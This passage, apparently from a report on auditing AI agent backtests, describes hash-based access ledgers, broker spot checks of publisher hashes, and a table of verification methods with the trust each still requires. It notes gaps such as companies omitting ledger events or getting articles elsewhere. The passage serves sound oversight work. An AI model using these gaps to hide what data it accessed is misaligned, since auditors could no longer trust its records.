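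A ledger entry from November 2026 can't show that the invented agent's article existed in May 2024, but a ledger started now could help with later tests. In 2029, an auditor could check whether an article used in a backtest has the same hash as an entry from 2027. A match would show that the text existed by 2027, even if another licensed company made the entry, but it wouldn't show that the simulated system would have had access to the text.

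The publisher supplies the hash and could misreport it, so by default the broker fetches 5% of the content again and compares the results. If the checks are random, a publisher that misreports 59 transactions has about a 95% chance of having at least one of them checked. As with repeated queries, the comparison works only if the content hasn't changed.

Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge two larger weaknesses: everyone has to trust the broker, and an AI company can leave events out or get the same article elsewhere. A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that an agent didn't read an article. The performance overhead is also uncertain, because the design has targets, such as less than 5 milliseconds per reported event, but no measurements yet.

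### Which temporal question each method can settle

| Method | Temporal question | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of committed records | Do more than about 2% of logged actions break the availability rule? | The log is complete, and its entries were true when the software wrote them |
| Repeat query under the auditor's own licence | Does the vendor's history contain this value as of the decision time? | The vendor's old versions and dates |
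| Certifier inside the restricted environment | Does the hidden content contain later information? | The certifier, and the origin of the files |
| Software auditor in protected hardware | Does a hidden document mention a particular later event? | The hardware, the language model's judgement, and the origin of the files |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Do all the committed dates fall before the decision time? | The dates themselves |
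| Access ledger | By what time had a company obtained this exact text? | The broker, and the hashes that the publisher and the company reported |
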